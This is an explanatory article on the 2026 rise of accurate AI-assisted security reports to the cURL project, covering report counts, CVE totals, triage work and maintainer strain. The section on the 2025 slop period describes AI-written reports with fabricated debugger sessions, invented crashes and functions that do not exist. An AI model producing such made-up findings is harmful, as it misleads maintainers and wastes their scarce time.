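# Accurate AI-found bug reports and overloaded open-source maintainers: Daniel Stenberg's account from cURL, 2026

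## What Stenberg said in April 2026, and what a vulnerability report is

cURL is a free, open-source program that moves data to and from internet addresses. Other programmers build its library, libcurl, into their own products, and so it runs inside phones, cars, televisions and printers. Outsiders who think they have found a vulnerability, a fault that someone could use to harm the software's users, can report it to the project. A handful of maintainers, the people who review changes, fix faults and publish releases, then check the report. In April 2026 the lead developer, Daniel Stenberg of Sweden, said that these reports had changed in kind. Through 2025 many of them had been AI-written accounts of faults that did not exist. Now people were using AI to find real faults, and their reports came in faster than a small team could comfortably handle. The flow has lasted. In his weekly email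 of 5 December 2026, Stenberg wrote that the project still received "quite a large amount" and had 19 vulnerabilities to announce with its next release.

### What cURL is and who looks after it

The program started on 11 November 1996 as httpget, a little over 100 lines of code by a Brazilian student, Rafael Sagula. Stenberg found it a few days later, as he recalls in *30 years of Internet transfers with curl* (2026). He wanted to fetch exchange rates for a chat-room bot that converted currencies. Sagula had little interest in dealing with Stenberg's corrections, so Stenberg took over as maintainer. He added protocols as he found better lists of rates on other kinds of server. In 1998, once the tool could upload as well as download, he renamed it cURL. By May 2026 it had grown to 176,000 non-blank lines of C and ran on more than 110 operating systems.

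The estimates of how many copies of cURL exist are Stenberg's own, and they are rough. He said up to 30 billion at the FOSDEM conference in February 2026, according to LWN, a news site for Linux and free software. In May he wrote "over twenty billion" in one blog post and "perhaps thirty billion" in another, *The pressure* (2026). Either number means more than two copies for every person alive. Most are inside devices whose owners have never heard of cURL.

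No company owns the project, and it isn't part of an umbrella foundation. Stenberg has worked on it full time since 2019, typically 50 hours a week. Security reports go to a small team that also makes the project's main decisions. Stenberg listed seven members in September 2025 (*From suspicion to published curl CVE*, 2025), and the team had six by October 2026 (*The 2026 curl team*, 2026). New members join by invitation. Stenberg describes the job as "mostly thankless work without a paycheck".

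Press accounts call the cURL team volunteers, which is a little misleading. Team membership is unpaid, but Stenberg and a few colleagues sell cURL support to companies, and those contracts let some of them work on it full time. cURL is well staffed for an open source project. Stenberg told the FOSDEM audience that the median number of maintainers per project is one. So if accurate reports can overwhelm cURL, far fewer would overwhelm a project with a single spare-time maintainer.

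### The April statements

In the first statement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog on 3 April, Stenberg said that the "AI slop tsunami" had turned into a "plain security report tsunami". Slop is a common word for worthless AI output, here meaning reports that are false from start to finish. "Less slop but lots of reports. Many of them really good," Stenberg wrote, adding that he now spent hours a day on them.

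Stenberg gave more detail in a LinkedIn post, which the Swedish electronics trade publication Elektroniktidningen quoted at length in its article *New problem*. He wrote that slop reports had stopped over the last few months and had been replaced by "an ever-increasing amount of really good security reports", nearly all made with the help of AI. He had heard the same from other projects, and maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js agreed in the replies.

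National media coverage followed. In an interview with the American broadcaster NPR, which Michigan Public carried on 11 April as *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (2026), Stenberg said that "almost all the bad" reports had gone. Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Finding More Bugs Than Open-Source Teams Can Fight Off* (2026), published on 17 April, began with the 181 reports that he and "six other volunteers" had received in 2025. Stenberg published his own fullest account, *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), on his blog on 22 April.

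Stenberg claims that AI slop has almost disappeared, that most reports are now accurate, and that there are more of them than a small team can handle. Any one of these claims could be true without the others. A project might stop receiving made-up reports and still get mostly mistaken ones, or it might get excellent reports at a pace it can handle.

**Slop has almost gone.** The change took less than a year. In May 2025 Stenberg wrote that the project had yet to see "a single valid security report done with AI help", and he had begun to ban on the spot anyone who sent slop. His slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), analyze one of these older reports. The bug was supposedly in a function that does not exist in cURL, and the report included a fabricated debugger session and a crash that does not happen.

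Stenberg credits better tools. When somebody on Mastodon, a social network, asked what cURL had done to bring the change about, Stenberg, who posts there as bagder, answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". But cURL had stopped paying for reports on 1 February, which might well have driven off people who sent rubbish in the hope of a reward. It is harder to see how that would have produced a stream of good reports, and Stenberg's better argument is that many other projects saw the same shift without having done what cURL did. He also wrote on LinkedIn that HackerOne, the commercial platform through which cURL receives private reports, had done "basically nothing new".

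**Most reports are accurate.** An accurate report identifies a real fault. Stenberg told NPR that he estimated about one report in ten described a vulnerability and the rest were mostly real bugs. Eleven days later, in *High-Quality Chaos*, he put the confirmation rate, the share of security reports that the project accepts as vulnerabilities, at 15 to 16 per cent. The two figures differ, but both were summaries of a fast-changing situation. Neither measures accuracy, because accurate reports also include those of real faults that don't affect security. In April he said only that the share of such reports was "significantly higher than before".

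Reporters seldom name the tool they used, so Stenberg infers AI's involvement partly from their prose. Michigan Public quotes him describing 400-line reports where a human would need 50 lines. By October he was more certain, writing in *ignore the slop* (2026) that every one of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent. A report's style is decent evidence that a language model wrote it, but weaker evidence that a model found the fault, since a person who found one by hand could ask an AI to write it up. Stenberg's other clue is that different people now send in near-identical, very detailed reports of the same fault, which he thinks human authors would not do.

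**There are too many reports.** In his weekly email of 18 April 2026, Stenberg wrote that a new report was arriving every 20 hours on average. The reports had to be dealt with as they arrived, he explained, or a backlog would form. "A better load to suffer under, but a load it is," he wrote. He was describing strain, but the Bloomberg headline goes further and describes teams that cannot fight off the bugs. OODA Loop's *AI Is Finding More Bugs Than Open-Source Teams Can Fight Off*, a short digest of the article, adds that the imbalance is "putting everybody at risk".

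The digest also names Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April and withheld from general release because it was so good at finding vulnerabilities. Mythos cannot explain the reports Stenberg was describing, because his "tsunami" remark predates the announcement, and in his weekly email of 24 April 2026 he wrote that, as far as he could tell, nobody had yet run Mythos on cURL's code. The reports came from people using tools that were already on sale. In the same email, he noted that two days after *High-Quality Chaos* appeared, cURL had gone several days without a report. He wondered whether he had jinxed it, or whether there was some truth in the jokes about AI having become too expensive. The pause did not last, but it is a reminder that the April rate was an average over a few weeks.

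### From a fault to an advisory

How can most reports be accurate when only about one in seven describes a vulnerability? An invented example shows how.

A user might give a download program a password for site A, and site A might reply with a redirect, an instruction to fetch the file from a different address. The program compares the two addresses and should send the password again only if both belong to site A. A mistake in the code could make this comparison go wrong whenever an address contains capital letters.

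In one version of the mistake, the program wrongly identifies site A as a different site, so it withholds the password and the download fails. This is a real fault with no security consequence, which Stenberg calls "just a bug". In another version, the program wrongly identifies a different site as site A and sends it the password. This is a vulnerability, because whoever runs that site now has the password. The mistake may be on the same line of code in both versions, and a report that points to that line is accurate either way.

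The most useful thing that someone who finds the fault can send the maintainers is a reproducer, a script or program that triggers the fault and so shows that it is real. For the password fault, it might start two small test servers, redirect from one to the other and print whatever the second one receives. Writing a reproducer used to be among the hardest parts of a reporter's job, but Stenberg said in October that with AI, producing one is "just a prompt or two".

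The maintainers then triage the report, deciding whether it is true, whether it concerns security and how urgent it is. Stenberg wrote that in 2025 somebody on the team usually replied within the hour, but the assessment could take from hours to several days and usually occupied several people. If the maintainers accept the report as a vulnerability, they grade its severity on the four levels in curl's vulnerability disclosure policy. The password fault could fit any of three levels.

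| Severity | Condition in the curl policy | The invented fault at this level |
|---|---|---|
| LOW | Very hard or unlikely to exploit, for instance because it depends on timing or a rare option | The password leaks only over a protocol that hardly anyone uses |
| MEDIUM | Less hard to exploit, but usually something else must also happen | The password leaks with a common option, if outsiders can also choose where site A redirects |
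| HIGH | Serious in itself, with real-world impact, and not hard to exploit | The password leaks on any redirect to another site |
| CRITICAL | A remote stranger can easily take over the system, in a common configuration, without any action by the user | None: a leaked password does not by itself let a stranger run code on the user's machine |

Many organisations instead score vulnerabilities with a numerical system called CVSS. The cURL team considers CVSS broken and does not use it, so other organisations assign their own scores to cURL's vulnerabilities, which may differ from the project's grades.

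Each accepted vulnerability gets a CVE, a number in a public catalogue that everyone can use to refer to the same fault. cURL has the right to assign its own CVEs. The maintainers also write a public advisory that describes the vulnerability, the affected versions and the fix. Stenberg's team writes these advisories with unusual care and traces each fault to the exact code change that introduced it.

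The project may keep the vulnerability secret until the advisory comes out, so that attackers don't learn of it before users can install a fix. This period is called the embargo. Under cURL's procedure in April 2026, it normally lasted until the next regular release, at most eight weeks away. The team added fixes for vulnerabilities rated LOW or MEDIUM to the public source code earlier, without mentioning security, but held back fixes for those rated HIGH or CRITICAL until about 48 hours before the release. About a week before the release, it privately warned the makers of open-source operating systems.

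An embargo makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find the same fault in the meantime. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the traffic-balancing program HAProxy, argued in the LinkedIn thread that this is no longer the case for faults that widely available tools can find. His reason, as Elektroniktidningen quotes him, was that someone can publish the same thing "again the next day". Stenberg later announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that from 26 October cURL would keep only HIGH and CRITICAL reports private.

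A bug bounty programme pays people who report vulnerabilities, usually more for severe ones. Before cURL ended its bounty, reporters could claim their money once the team had published the case. Now they receive only public credit in the advisory.

### Accurate does not mean dangerous

Many real faults fall outside cURL's definition of a vulnerability. Its policy excludes small memory leaks, transfers that never end, and loops that keep the processor fully busy for a while but eventually stop. If a malicious server can make cURL crash but do nothing worse, the team will probably treat that as an ordinary bug too, reasoning that such a server could do as much harm by sending data very slowly or in enormous amounts. Faults that appear only when another program uses libcurl in a way its documentation forbids usually don't count either. A reporter can therefore get every technical detail right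 and still be wrong to call the fault a security problem. Stenberg described the new reports in his October slides as "Polished, professional, often wrong about security".

The faults that do qualify as vulnerabilities have mostly been minor. Stenberg counted two graded above MEDIUM among the about eighty that cURL confirmed in the five years or so before September 2025. In late May 2026, well into the surge in reports, Stenberg wrote that the latest vulnerability graded HIGH dated from October 2023. The April statements should therefore be read as describing the work of finding out which reports matter, not as a warning that AI had shown cURL to be unsafe. A reporter's own opinion helps little with that work, since AI tools and human reporters are both, according to Stenberg, bad at telling bugs from vulnerabilities.

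Even the maintainers don't always find it easy to tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. On 17 April, the day Bloomberg's article appeared, Stenberg confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the coming release. According to his weekly email, he later withdrew the confirmation and classed the fault as "just a bug", which left six.

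## cURL's own records: from false reports to accurate ones

cURL received 86 security reports in 2024 and 181 in 2025. By late spring 2026 it was getting more than one a day, and for several days in October about ten a day. The rise in volume is therefore easy to confirm. Stenberg's claim that most reports are accurate also holds, but by a modest margin. Roughly 58 per cent of the reports in 2026 identified a real fault, and nearly three quarters of those faults were plain bugs.

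Most of the counts come from HackerOne, and Stenberg reports them in blog posts and weekly emails. The project also publishes a numbered list of its CVEs, so anyone can check some of what he writes.

### The slop period

cURL was receiving bad reports before AI slop appeared. Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* (October 2024) covers the first five and a half years of the bounty programme, during which people sent in 477 reports. The team confirmed 73 of them as vulnerabilities (15.4 per cent) and classed 92 as plain bugs (19.4 per cent). Another 311, nearly two thirds, described no fault. Some reporters had just run a scanner on cURL's website and submitted the results, hoping to get paid.

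Stenberg didn't mind these reports much, because the team could dismiss most of them within minutes. He worried more about "good crap", his term for long, well-presented reports that were wrong but slow to disprove. Language models made that kind of report easy to write.

The report that exhausted Stenberg's patience arrived in the spring of 2025. It warned of security problems in a function that does not exist in cURL, according to the German technology site heise online, in *cURL maintainer*. Stenberg then added a checkbox to the HackerOne form asking whether the reporter had used AI, and anyone who ticked it could expect many follow-up questions.

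The report in his October 2026 slides, with its fabricated debugger session and crash, is of the same type. It includes made-up values for the processor's registers, the small storage slots that hold the data the processor is working on, at the moment of the supposed crash. A genuine researcher might well include register values, since they help show whether an attacker could take control of the program. A maintainer who takes such a report seriously has to search for the function and try to reproduce the crash before rejecting it.

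Slop of this kind was always a minority of submissions. In July 2025 Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that it made up about 20 per cent of the year's submissions so far, and that about 5 per cent had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. The rest included plain bugs and a growing amount of what he called human slop, which was just as worthless but not obviously machine-written. He suspected AI in many of those reports too, so 20 per cent is best read as a minimum.

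If cURL had eliminated every report it labelled as AI slop in early 2025 and nothing else had changed, the confirmation rate would have risen from 5 per cent to a little over 6. For most reports to be accurate in 2026, the other 80 per cent had to improve as well.

cURL also had a worse 2025 than comparable projects. HackerOne compared it with other open-source programmes that paid bounties, including those of Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their volumes had stayed flat or fallen slightly while cURL's rose sharply. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg suspected that the money was a big part of the explanation. But the other programmes paid too, so money can't be all of it, and he left the question open. A project that had less slop to begin with would not see as large an improvement as cURL did.

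Good AI-assisted reports had started to arrive while the slop was still getting worse. The first that Stenberg recognised came from Google's Big Sleep team in August 2025, three months after he wrote that he had never seen a valid one. By 13 December three vulnerabilities were awaiting publication, all found by people using AI-powered tools. In the same week, two of the six reports on HackerOne were clearly slop.

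### How many reports

Stenberg counts reports variously by the year, week or hour, so the table converts his figures into the average time between reports. "Pending" CVEs are confirmed vulnerabilities that the team has not yet announced. Their number resets to zero after each release.

| Period | Reports received | Average gap | What the team made of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 86 | 102 hours | About 15% vulnerabilities |
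| January to early July 2025 | About 2 a week | 84 hours | About 5% vulnerabilities, about 20% AI slop |
| Summer 2025 | 3 to 4 a week | 42 to 56 hours | "A small fraction" vulnerabilities |
| 2025 as a whole | 181 | 48 hours | Under 5% vulnerabilities |
| Three weeks to 27 December 2025 | 27 | 19 hours | 2 vulnerabilities, several slop reports |
| Week to 11 April 2026 | 7 | 24 hours | 1 vulnerability |
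| Mid-April 2026 | One every 20 hours | 20 hours | 15 to 16% vulnerabilities |
| One day in mid-May 2026 | 18 | 80 minutes | 7 CVEs pending four days later |
| Late May and early June 2026 | More than 1 a day | Under 24 hours | 13 CVEs pending on 5 June |
| Several days from 17 October 2026 | About 10 a day | 2.4 hours | 13 CVEs pending on 24 October |
| 20 October to 14 November 2026 | More than 50 on GitHub | Under 12 hours | 18 CVEs pending on 14 November |
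| Early December 2026 | "Quite a large amount" | No figure | 19 CVEs pending on 5 December |

One report every 20 hours amounts to 438 a year, 2.4 times the 181 reports of 2025. Four days later, in *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg put the rate at "about double" that of 2025. The figures probably differ because they are based on different weeks. In the week to 11 April the team received seven reports, a rate of 365 a year, which is almost exactly twice the 2025 total. In late May, in *The pressure*, he again put the rate at double that of 2025, and at four to five times that of 2024.

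Submissions surged at the end of 2025, but the average for the year doesn't show this. Stenberg reported six, twelve and nine new submissions on HackerOne in three successive weeks of December. That makes 27 in 21 days, or one every 19 hours, slightly faster than in mid-April, so the surge began before the reports improved.

Two of those 27 reports, or 7 per cent, described vulnerabilities. The team confirmed another that month that it had received by a different route. By April, reports were coming in at about the same pace, but the confirmation rate had doubled. Three weeks is a short period, and Stenberg thought Christmas was possibly the most intense part of the year. Still, the main change between December and April seems to have been in the content of the reports.

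Reports jumped again in May, when the team received 18 within 24 hours on a Thursday public holiday in Sweden. Stenberg said that would have been two months' worth two years earlier, which roughly matches the earlier rate of 86 reports a year, or about seven a month. In October he set aside a Saturday to catch up, but about ten new reports a day arrived over that weekend and the days that followed. That pace, which lasted only days, would bring 3,650 reports in a year, twenty times as many as in 2025.

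There were also quieter periods outside the project's July pause. On 24 August Stenberg wrote on Mastodon that only three CVEs were pending. Stanislav Fort of AISLE, which sells AI-powered security scanning, quotes the post in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (2026). AISLE then ran its own system on the code, and nine days later the project announced nine vulnerabilities. By 25 September another 22 were pending. Evidently, a few people with a new tool can change a month's figures.

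Counts since late October are hard to compare with earlier ones. Reports of minor vulnerabilities now go to the public issue tracker on GitHub, along with ordinary bugs. Stenberg noted in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) that reporters there don't always mention security in the title, so a maintainer has to spot the claim and label it. By 14 November he had counted more than 50 reports since the change. In the same period Anthropic, which scans open-source code, had sent cURL 45 findings in a single email, and Stenberg had entered them in the tracker one by one. He doesn't say whether the 50 include these findings, which could be counted as one report or as 45. On 5 December he wrote that counting had become harder, and gave no rate.

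### How many are accurate

In the years before 2025, the cURL team confirmed more than 15 per cent of reports as vulnerabilities. The rate then fell below 5 per cent. In November 2025, Stenberg noted that cURL had never received so many reports and that the confirmed share was the lowest in many years. By 22 April 2026, the rate had returned to 15 to 16 per cent.

Accurate reports include those that found real bugs that weren't vulnerabilities, as well as confirmed vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), published in November, Stenberg wrote that about 43 per cent of the vulnerability reports received earlier in the year were in the first group. Adding that to the April confirmation rate means that 58 or 59 per cent of reports were accurate.

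The two figures cover different periods: the confirmation rate is for the weeks before 22 April, while the 43 per cent is an average over most of 2026. The November post allows a rough check. Anthropic's batch had a confirmation rate of 11 per cent, which Stenberg called lower than the 2026 average. If so, adding the 43 per cent puts the share of accurate reports for the year above 54 per cent. Either way, most reports were accurate, though "most" here means about six in ten.

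Before October 2024 the same sum came to about 35 per cent. Almost all of the improvement since then is in plain bugs, which rose from 19 to 43 per cent of reports, while the confirmation rate has only returned to its earlier level. So a report sent to cURL in 2026 is much more likely to identify a real fault than one from the early 2020s, but no more likely to identify a vulnerability.

cURL still receives reports that identify no fault. If they make up about 42 per cent of the total, then at the mid-April rate cURL would receive some 180 of them a year, as many as all the reports it received in 2025. Most are not slop, which Stenberg describes as "practically gone" since the spring. Several of the April cases turned out to concern unclear documentation, which could also mislead a careful person. Stenberg does not explain how duplicate reports affect his percentages.

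All these percentages depend on the judgement of cURL's own team, which explains every rejection under the project's disclosure policy. In the autumn of 2026 the team raised its standard for a LOW vulnerability, and it now classes more far-fetched cases as "just a bug". Stenberg complained of AI models combining options in sequences that no real application would ever use. Because of the stricter standard, a lower confirmation rate at the end of 2026 would not necessarily mean that the reports had become worse.

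The combined figure is less sensitive to this, because when the team moves a fault from LOW to plain bug, the confirmation rate falls and the plain-bug share rises by the same amount. In Anthropic's batch, the team accepted five of the 45 findings as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as plain bugs, so 91 per cent were accurate even though the confirmation rate was lower than usual.

If cURL refuses to issue a CVE for a real vulnerability, the finder can appeal within the CVE programme, and someone else may issue it. Since October, anyone has also been able to read the team's public assessments on GitHub and dispute them.

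These percentages cover all reports, so they don't isolate the effect of AI. Stenberg infers from the style and length of the recent reports that nearly all of them involved it. The percentages are good evidence that reports improved during the period when he was seeing signs of AI in nearly all of them. They don't show how AI-assisted reports compare with unaided ones from the same month, because by his account there were hardly any unaided reports left.

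### How serious the vulnerabilities are

Hardly any of the new vulnerabilities are severe. Of the 21 most recent entries on cURL's list of CVEs in early September 2026, published in June and September, 18 were rated LOW and three MEDIUM. One of the MEDIUM vulnerabilities could leak an old password for a proxy, a server that passes on traffic for others. One of the LOW ones made cURL send an outdated "referer", the web address showing where a request came from.

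In October, the team received a report that it graded HIGH, the first since 2023, and it moved up the next release to get the fix out. The flaw could in principle let a malicious server run its own code on the machine of anyone who uploaded a file to it. The team did not grade it CRITICAL because the attacker would need a lot of luck, and Stenberg thought a crash was much more likely.

cURL published 69 vulnerabilities between January and mid-October 2026, one of them rated HIGH, compared with three of 73 in the bounty programme's first five and a half years. The numbers are small enough that the difference could easily be chance, but they don't support the idea that AI has uncovered many serious flaws in cURL. The vulnerabilities pending in November were all public, which under the new rules means that the team considered none of them worse than MEDIUM.

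Severe reports were already scarce before the policy changed. Stenberg wrote that over the previous few years, the team could quickly rate more than 90 per cent of all submissions below HIGH. He had almost never seen a reporter understate how serious a flaw was.

### The forecast of 50 CVEs

cURL published nine vulnerabilities in 2025. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg predicted that it might publish "closer to 50" in 2026, a forecast that turned out to be far too low.

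By 11 May 2026, cURL had published 188 CVEs in its history. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that the twelve then pending would bring the 2026 total to 30, so 18 of the 188 belonged to 2026. The release of 14 October took the overall number to 239, which puts the 2026 total at 69 by that date.

| Release date | New CVEs | Total since the project began | Total for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to April 2026 | 18 | 188 | 18 |
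| 24 June | 18 | 206 | 36 |
| 2 September | 9 | 215 | 45 |
| 14 October | 24 | 239 | 69 |
| 9 December (pending on 5 December) | 19 | 258 | 88 |

cURL passed 50 on 14 October, when it published 24 CVEs in one day, a record for a single release cycle even though the cycle was two weeks shorter than usual. If all 19 pending CVEs come out on 9 December, the total for the year will be 88. That is about three quarters more than Stenberg forecast in April and nearly ten times the total for 2025.

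Stenberg noticed early that his estimate was too low. In late May he expected at least 60. On 5 June he wrote "maybe 60 or so", and a week later he expected more than 70. By then cURL was certain to have more CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined.

The April forecast was cautious even by the figures Stenberg had at the time. The first four months brought 18 CVEs, a pace that would have given 54 for the year. At his rates of 438 reports a year and 15.5 per cent confirmed, the total would have been 68 vulnerabilities. Both calculations assume that reports would keep arriving at the same rate, which they did not.

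A looser definition of a vulnerability doesn't easily explain the excess, since the team was tightening its definition. The stricter definition may already have affected the last release of the year. Between 24 October and 14 November the number of pending CVEs rose from 13 to 18, an increase equal to the five the team accepted from Anthropic's batch. Three weeks later it was 19, even though new reports kept arriving steadily.

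The team's time also limits the total. In the first week of December, Anthropic sent another 25 findings and rated them all LOW. The maintainers needed to finish the release, so they put off reviewing them until afterwards.

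## The work that one accurate report creates

The number of reports understates how much cURL's workload grew in 2026. In the spring, reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, but by mid-October the project had published nearly eight times as many vulnerabilities as in all of 2025. For each one, the maintainers had to write and test a fix, identify the affected versions, publish an advisory and prepare a release, none of which a false report requires.

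### From arrival to release

On 20 May 2026, Joshua Rogers of AISLE reported a fault in cURL's support for HTTP/2, one of the protocols that carry web traffic. According to curl's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026), an application could trigger it by setting a rarely used option, resetting the transfer and then closing it. During the last step, libcurl would try to modify memory it had already given up, an error called a use-after-free. This can be dangerous because the memory may by then hold something else, including data from an attacker.

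The team first acknowledges a report, so that the reporter knows a human has seen it. Then the maintainers try to reproduce the fault. For this one, they could run the three steps under Valgrind, a tool that checks how a program uses memory, and see an error. If a report comes without a reproducer, the team has to write one. It needs one anyway as the basis for an automated test that stops the fault from coming back.

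Next, the maintainers decide whether the fault is a vulnerability and agree on a severity with the reporter. They graded this one LOW. Stefan Eissing fixed it by removing the feature, so the option has done nothing since the June release.

The team also has to find out when the fault first appeared. Developers do this by bisection. They test a version from halfway through the project's history for the fault, then repeat the test on the half that must contain the change that introduced it. In his notes on the September release, Stenberg counted 39,608 code changes in total, so searching them all would take about 16 tests. The fault Rogers reported dated from version 7.88.0 and had been in cURL for more than three years.

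Then somebody writes the advisory. curl's rules call for it to cover the flaw, the affected versions, the fix, advice to users, a timeline and credits. The writer also fills in 14 data fields, which scripts turn into web pages and machine-readable files. Getting the CVE is the quickest step, which Stenberg describes in *a CVE dispute* (2026) as "just an API call".

cURL published the advisory and the corrected version together on 24 June, 35 days after Rogers's report. Such intervals are a poor guide to effort, since a finished fix often just waits for the next release. The team confirmed October's HIGH vulnerability within hours of receiving it on 15 September, Stenberg wrote, but shipped the fix about four weeks later, even though it had brought the release forward.

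Fixing a vulnerability in cURL can also mean fixing older versions. Some companies avoid new releases because any change might break their products, so Stenberg and his colleagues sell them long-term versions called Rock-solid curl. About three older branches are maintained at any time, each for five years, and security fixes must go into every affected branch. For one vulnerability rated LOW and published in October, curl's public data list fixes in 8.14.3, 8.16.2 and 8.20.2 as well as in the new 8.23.0.

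Stenberg wrote in *Rock-solid curl* (2024), when he launched the service, that he would make these releases himself. For the release due on 9 December 2026, which has 19 CVEs, the team was backporting 43 patches. Stenberg called the older branches the primary reason a release now takes more work than it used to. He took on this extra work for paying customers, and a project that supports only its latest version doesn't have it.

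### Why accurate reports take longer

The team can close a false report as soon as they find that one essential claim is wrong, such as when the function it names does not exist. An accurate report passes that check, and each later decision about it creates more work.

| Task | False report | Plain bug | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge, read and try to reproduce | Yes | Yes | Yes |
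| Explain why it is not a vulnerability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Write a fix and a test | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agree a severity and find the change that introduced it | No | No | Yes |
| Write the advisory and assign a CVE | No | No | Yes |
| Carry the fix back to older branches | No | Only if important | Yes |

In July 2025, Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. Most reports were wrong at the time, so the figure mainly reflects time spent reading and rejecting them. Some colleagues, he added, might have only three hours a week for cURL, so one difficult report could take up all of that time.

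AI has made bug reports slower to read. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg complained that the explanations in these very long reports were convoluted and often repeated themselves several times. Skimming is risky because the condition that decides whether a fault matters may appear only once. At the mid-April rate, reports of 400 lines each would total about 3,400 lines a week, and several people have to read them.

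Stenberg's remedy, set out in his 2026 guide *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, is for reporters to begin with a few sentences they have written themselves about the problem and the harm it does. He argues that anyone who can't write this introduction doesn't yet understand the flaw well enough to report it. He also asks reporters to provide a reproducer, a patch and the earliest affected version, and to stay available for questions. Even a patch that is 80 per cent complete is useful. Reporters with several findings should ask how the team wants to receive them.

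AI has also made part of the job quicker, since reporters now often supply good reproducers. Stenberg hasn't published measurements showing whether this saves as much time as the long texts take up. But a reproducer mostly helps establish that the fault is real, and the harder decision comes after that.

### The line between a bug and a vulnerability

A reproducer can prove that libcurl does something wrong, but whether anyone is in danger depends on how applications use libcurl, which the maintainers can't see. They have to imagine who might run into the fault and what an attacker would need to control.

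For this reason, a report from late 2025 took more than six months to settle. It concerned certificates, the files websites use to prove their identity. A certificate for `*.example.com` is valid for names such as `shop.example.com`. cURL also accepted it for `.example.com`, with nothing before the dot, which the standard forbids. Accepting the wrong certificate is normally a serious error because it can let an impostor pose as the real site.

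But the internet's naming system doesn't allow a name that starts with a dot. A victim would have to use such a name on a machine specially configured to find an address for it, and the attacker would have to run an impostor site at that address. The team fixed the bug on 8 December 2025 and added tests, then kept discussing whether it deserved a CVE. The team decided that the risk was "lower than LOW".

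The reporter appealed to MITRE, the American organisation that rules on such disputes. MITRE asked Stenberg for his reasons in February, May and June, and he sent much the same answer each time. It agreed with him on 24 June, by which time the code had been correct for half a year.

Another flaw, which the team graded LOW, did get a CVE. According to curl's *CVE-2026-18924* (2026), it occurs only if an application turns on two particular features, connects over HTTP/2 to a server that sends it unrequested data, and then accepts that data. This combination is also unlikely, but a developer could arrive at it by using documented options, whereas the leading-dot case requires a name that shouldn't exist. Reasonable people could set the threshold for a CVE elsewhere.

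Disagreement about severity continues after publication. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw that Rogers reported a score of 9.8 out of 10, or CRITICAL, while cURL rates it LOW. Part of the gap probably comes from the CVSS scoring rules, which require scorers to assume that the software is already set up in the vulnerable way. The cURL team takes into account how rarely it is set up that way.

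A CVE also makes work for other people, which is one reason Stenberg wants to avoid needless ones. Security teams around the world have to find the affected versions and update them. In August 2026, Stenberg met the IT staff of a large American power infrastructure company whose scanner had flagged an old copy of libcurl on a Windows computer. They wanted him to update it, and he had to explain that only the maker of the program that had installed it could safely do so.

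### When reports outrun the hours

cURL was receiving one report every 20 hours in mid-April, according to Stenberg, or 8.4 a week. If each report takes an average of six person-hours, together they take 50.4 hours a week, which is all of Stenberg's usual working week. The six-hour average is an assumption, near the middle of the range implied by Stenberg's 2025 figures. At 1.5 hours each, the reports would take about 13 hours a week, and at 12 hours each they would fill the weeks of two people working as much as he does.

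A team with exactly 50 hours a week for reports could handle 8.33 of them a week. The next table shows how many reports would be waiting after a year if they arrived at a steady rate slightly above that.

| One report every | Reports a week | Waiting after a year | Work waiting, in 50-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 8.4 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 19 hours | 8.8 | 26 | 3.2 |
| 18 hours | 9.3 | 52 | 6.2 |
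| 16 hours | 10.5 | 113 | 13.5 |

An increase from one report every 20 hours to one every 18 is only 11 per cent. Yet after a year, a new report would wait more than six weeks before anyone looked at it. Any vulnerability in the queue would stay unfixed for at least that long.

Reports don't arrive at a steady pace, which makes things worse. The 18 that arrived within 24 hours in May would take 108 hours of work under the same assumption. A team with ten hours a week to spare after handling its normal flow of reports would need eleven weeks to catch up.

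In a simple model of a queue, where reports arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the average number of open reports is u/(1 − u), where u is the share of the available time that reports take up. On average, four reports are open when u is 80 per cent, nine at 90 per cent and nineteen at 95 per cent. At 100 per cent, the average keeps growing. A team therefore needs spare time to keep up, even if it has enough time for the average load.

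cURL has more than one person's hours to draw on, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not describe its actual backlog. The team has mostly kept up with security reports by letting other work wait. When Stenberg wrote about Anthropic's first batch in November, the maintainers had assessed every finding, but eleven of the real bugs still had no fix.

### Stenberg's account of the strain

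In *The pressure*, published on 26 May, Stenberg wrote that he was working more than ever before and spending almost all his days on the list of reported security issues. His wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. He was worried about his teammates and thought he might soon have to cut his own hours to get some "breathing time".

Stenberg described the pressure as mainly mental. A growing list of possible security problems that nobody has checked "takes a mental toll", because any of them might be serious. He conceded that the team could ignore the reports, but said its members felt responsible for software they had helped put into so many devices. He and some colleagues also have a contractual duty to supply secure releases to their support customers.

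Other work suffered. On 5 June, shortly before a release, Stenberg told readers of his weekly email that he had apologised to the project's mailing list for not merging more of the code changes people had submitted, which security reports had kept him from reviewing. He had also skipped several weekly emails, although he blamed this partly on travel, some of it for pleasure, and felt he had agreed to too many talks that spring. In August, after the July break, he recalled that vulnerability reports had "sucked all the air out the room".

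Christopher Kunz of heise online wrote in *Comment* that Stenberg's principles were "literally making him and his team sick". Stenberg had written about exhaustion, worry and the risk of burning out, but he hadn't said that anyone was ill.

In *The pressure*, Stenberg also wrote that every reported problem leads to a fix and makes cURL a better product. The benefit varies widely between reports. In November he noted that AI tends to find bugs that no user has ever run into, and fixing those may help hardly anyone. Fixes can also attract more reports, because as soon as cURL announces a batch of vulnerabilities, researchers have their AI models search the fixes for omissions and the rest of the code for similar mistakes.

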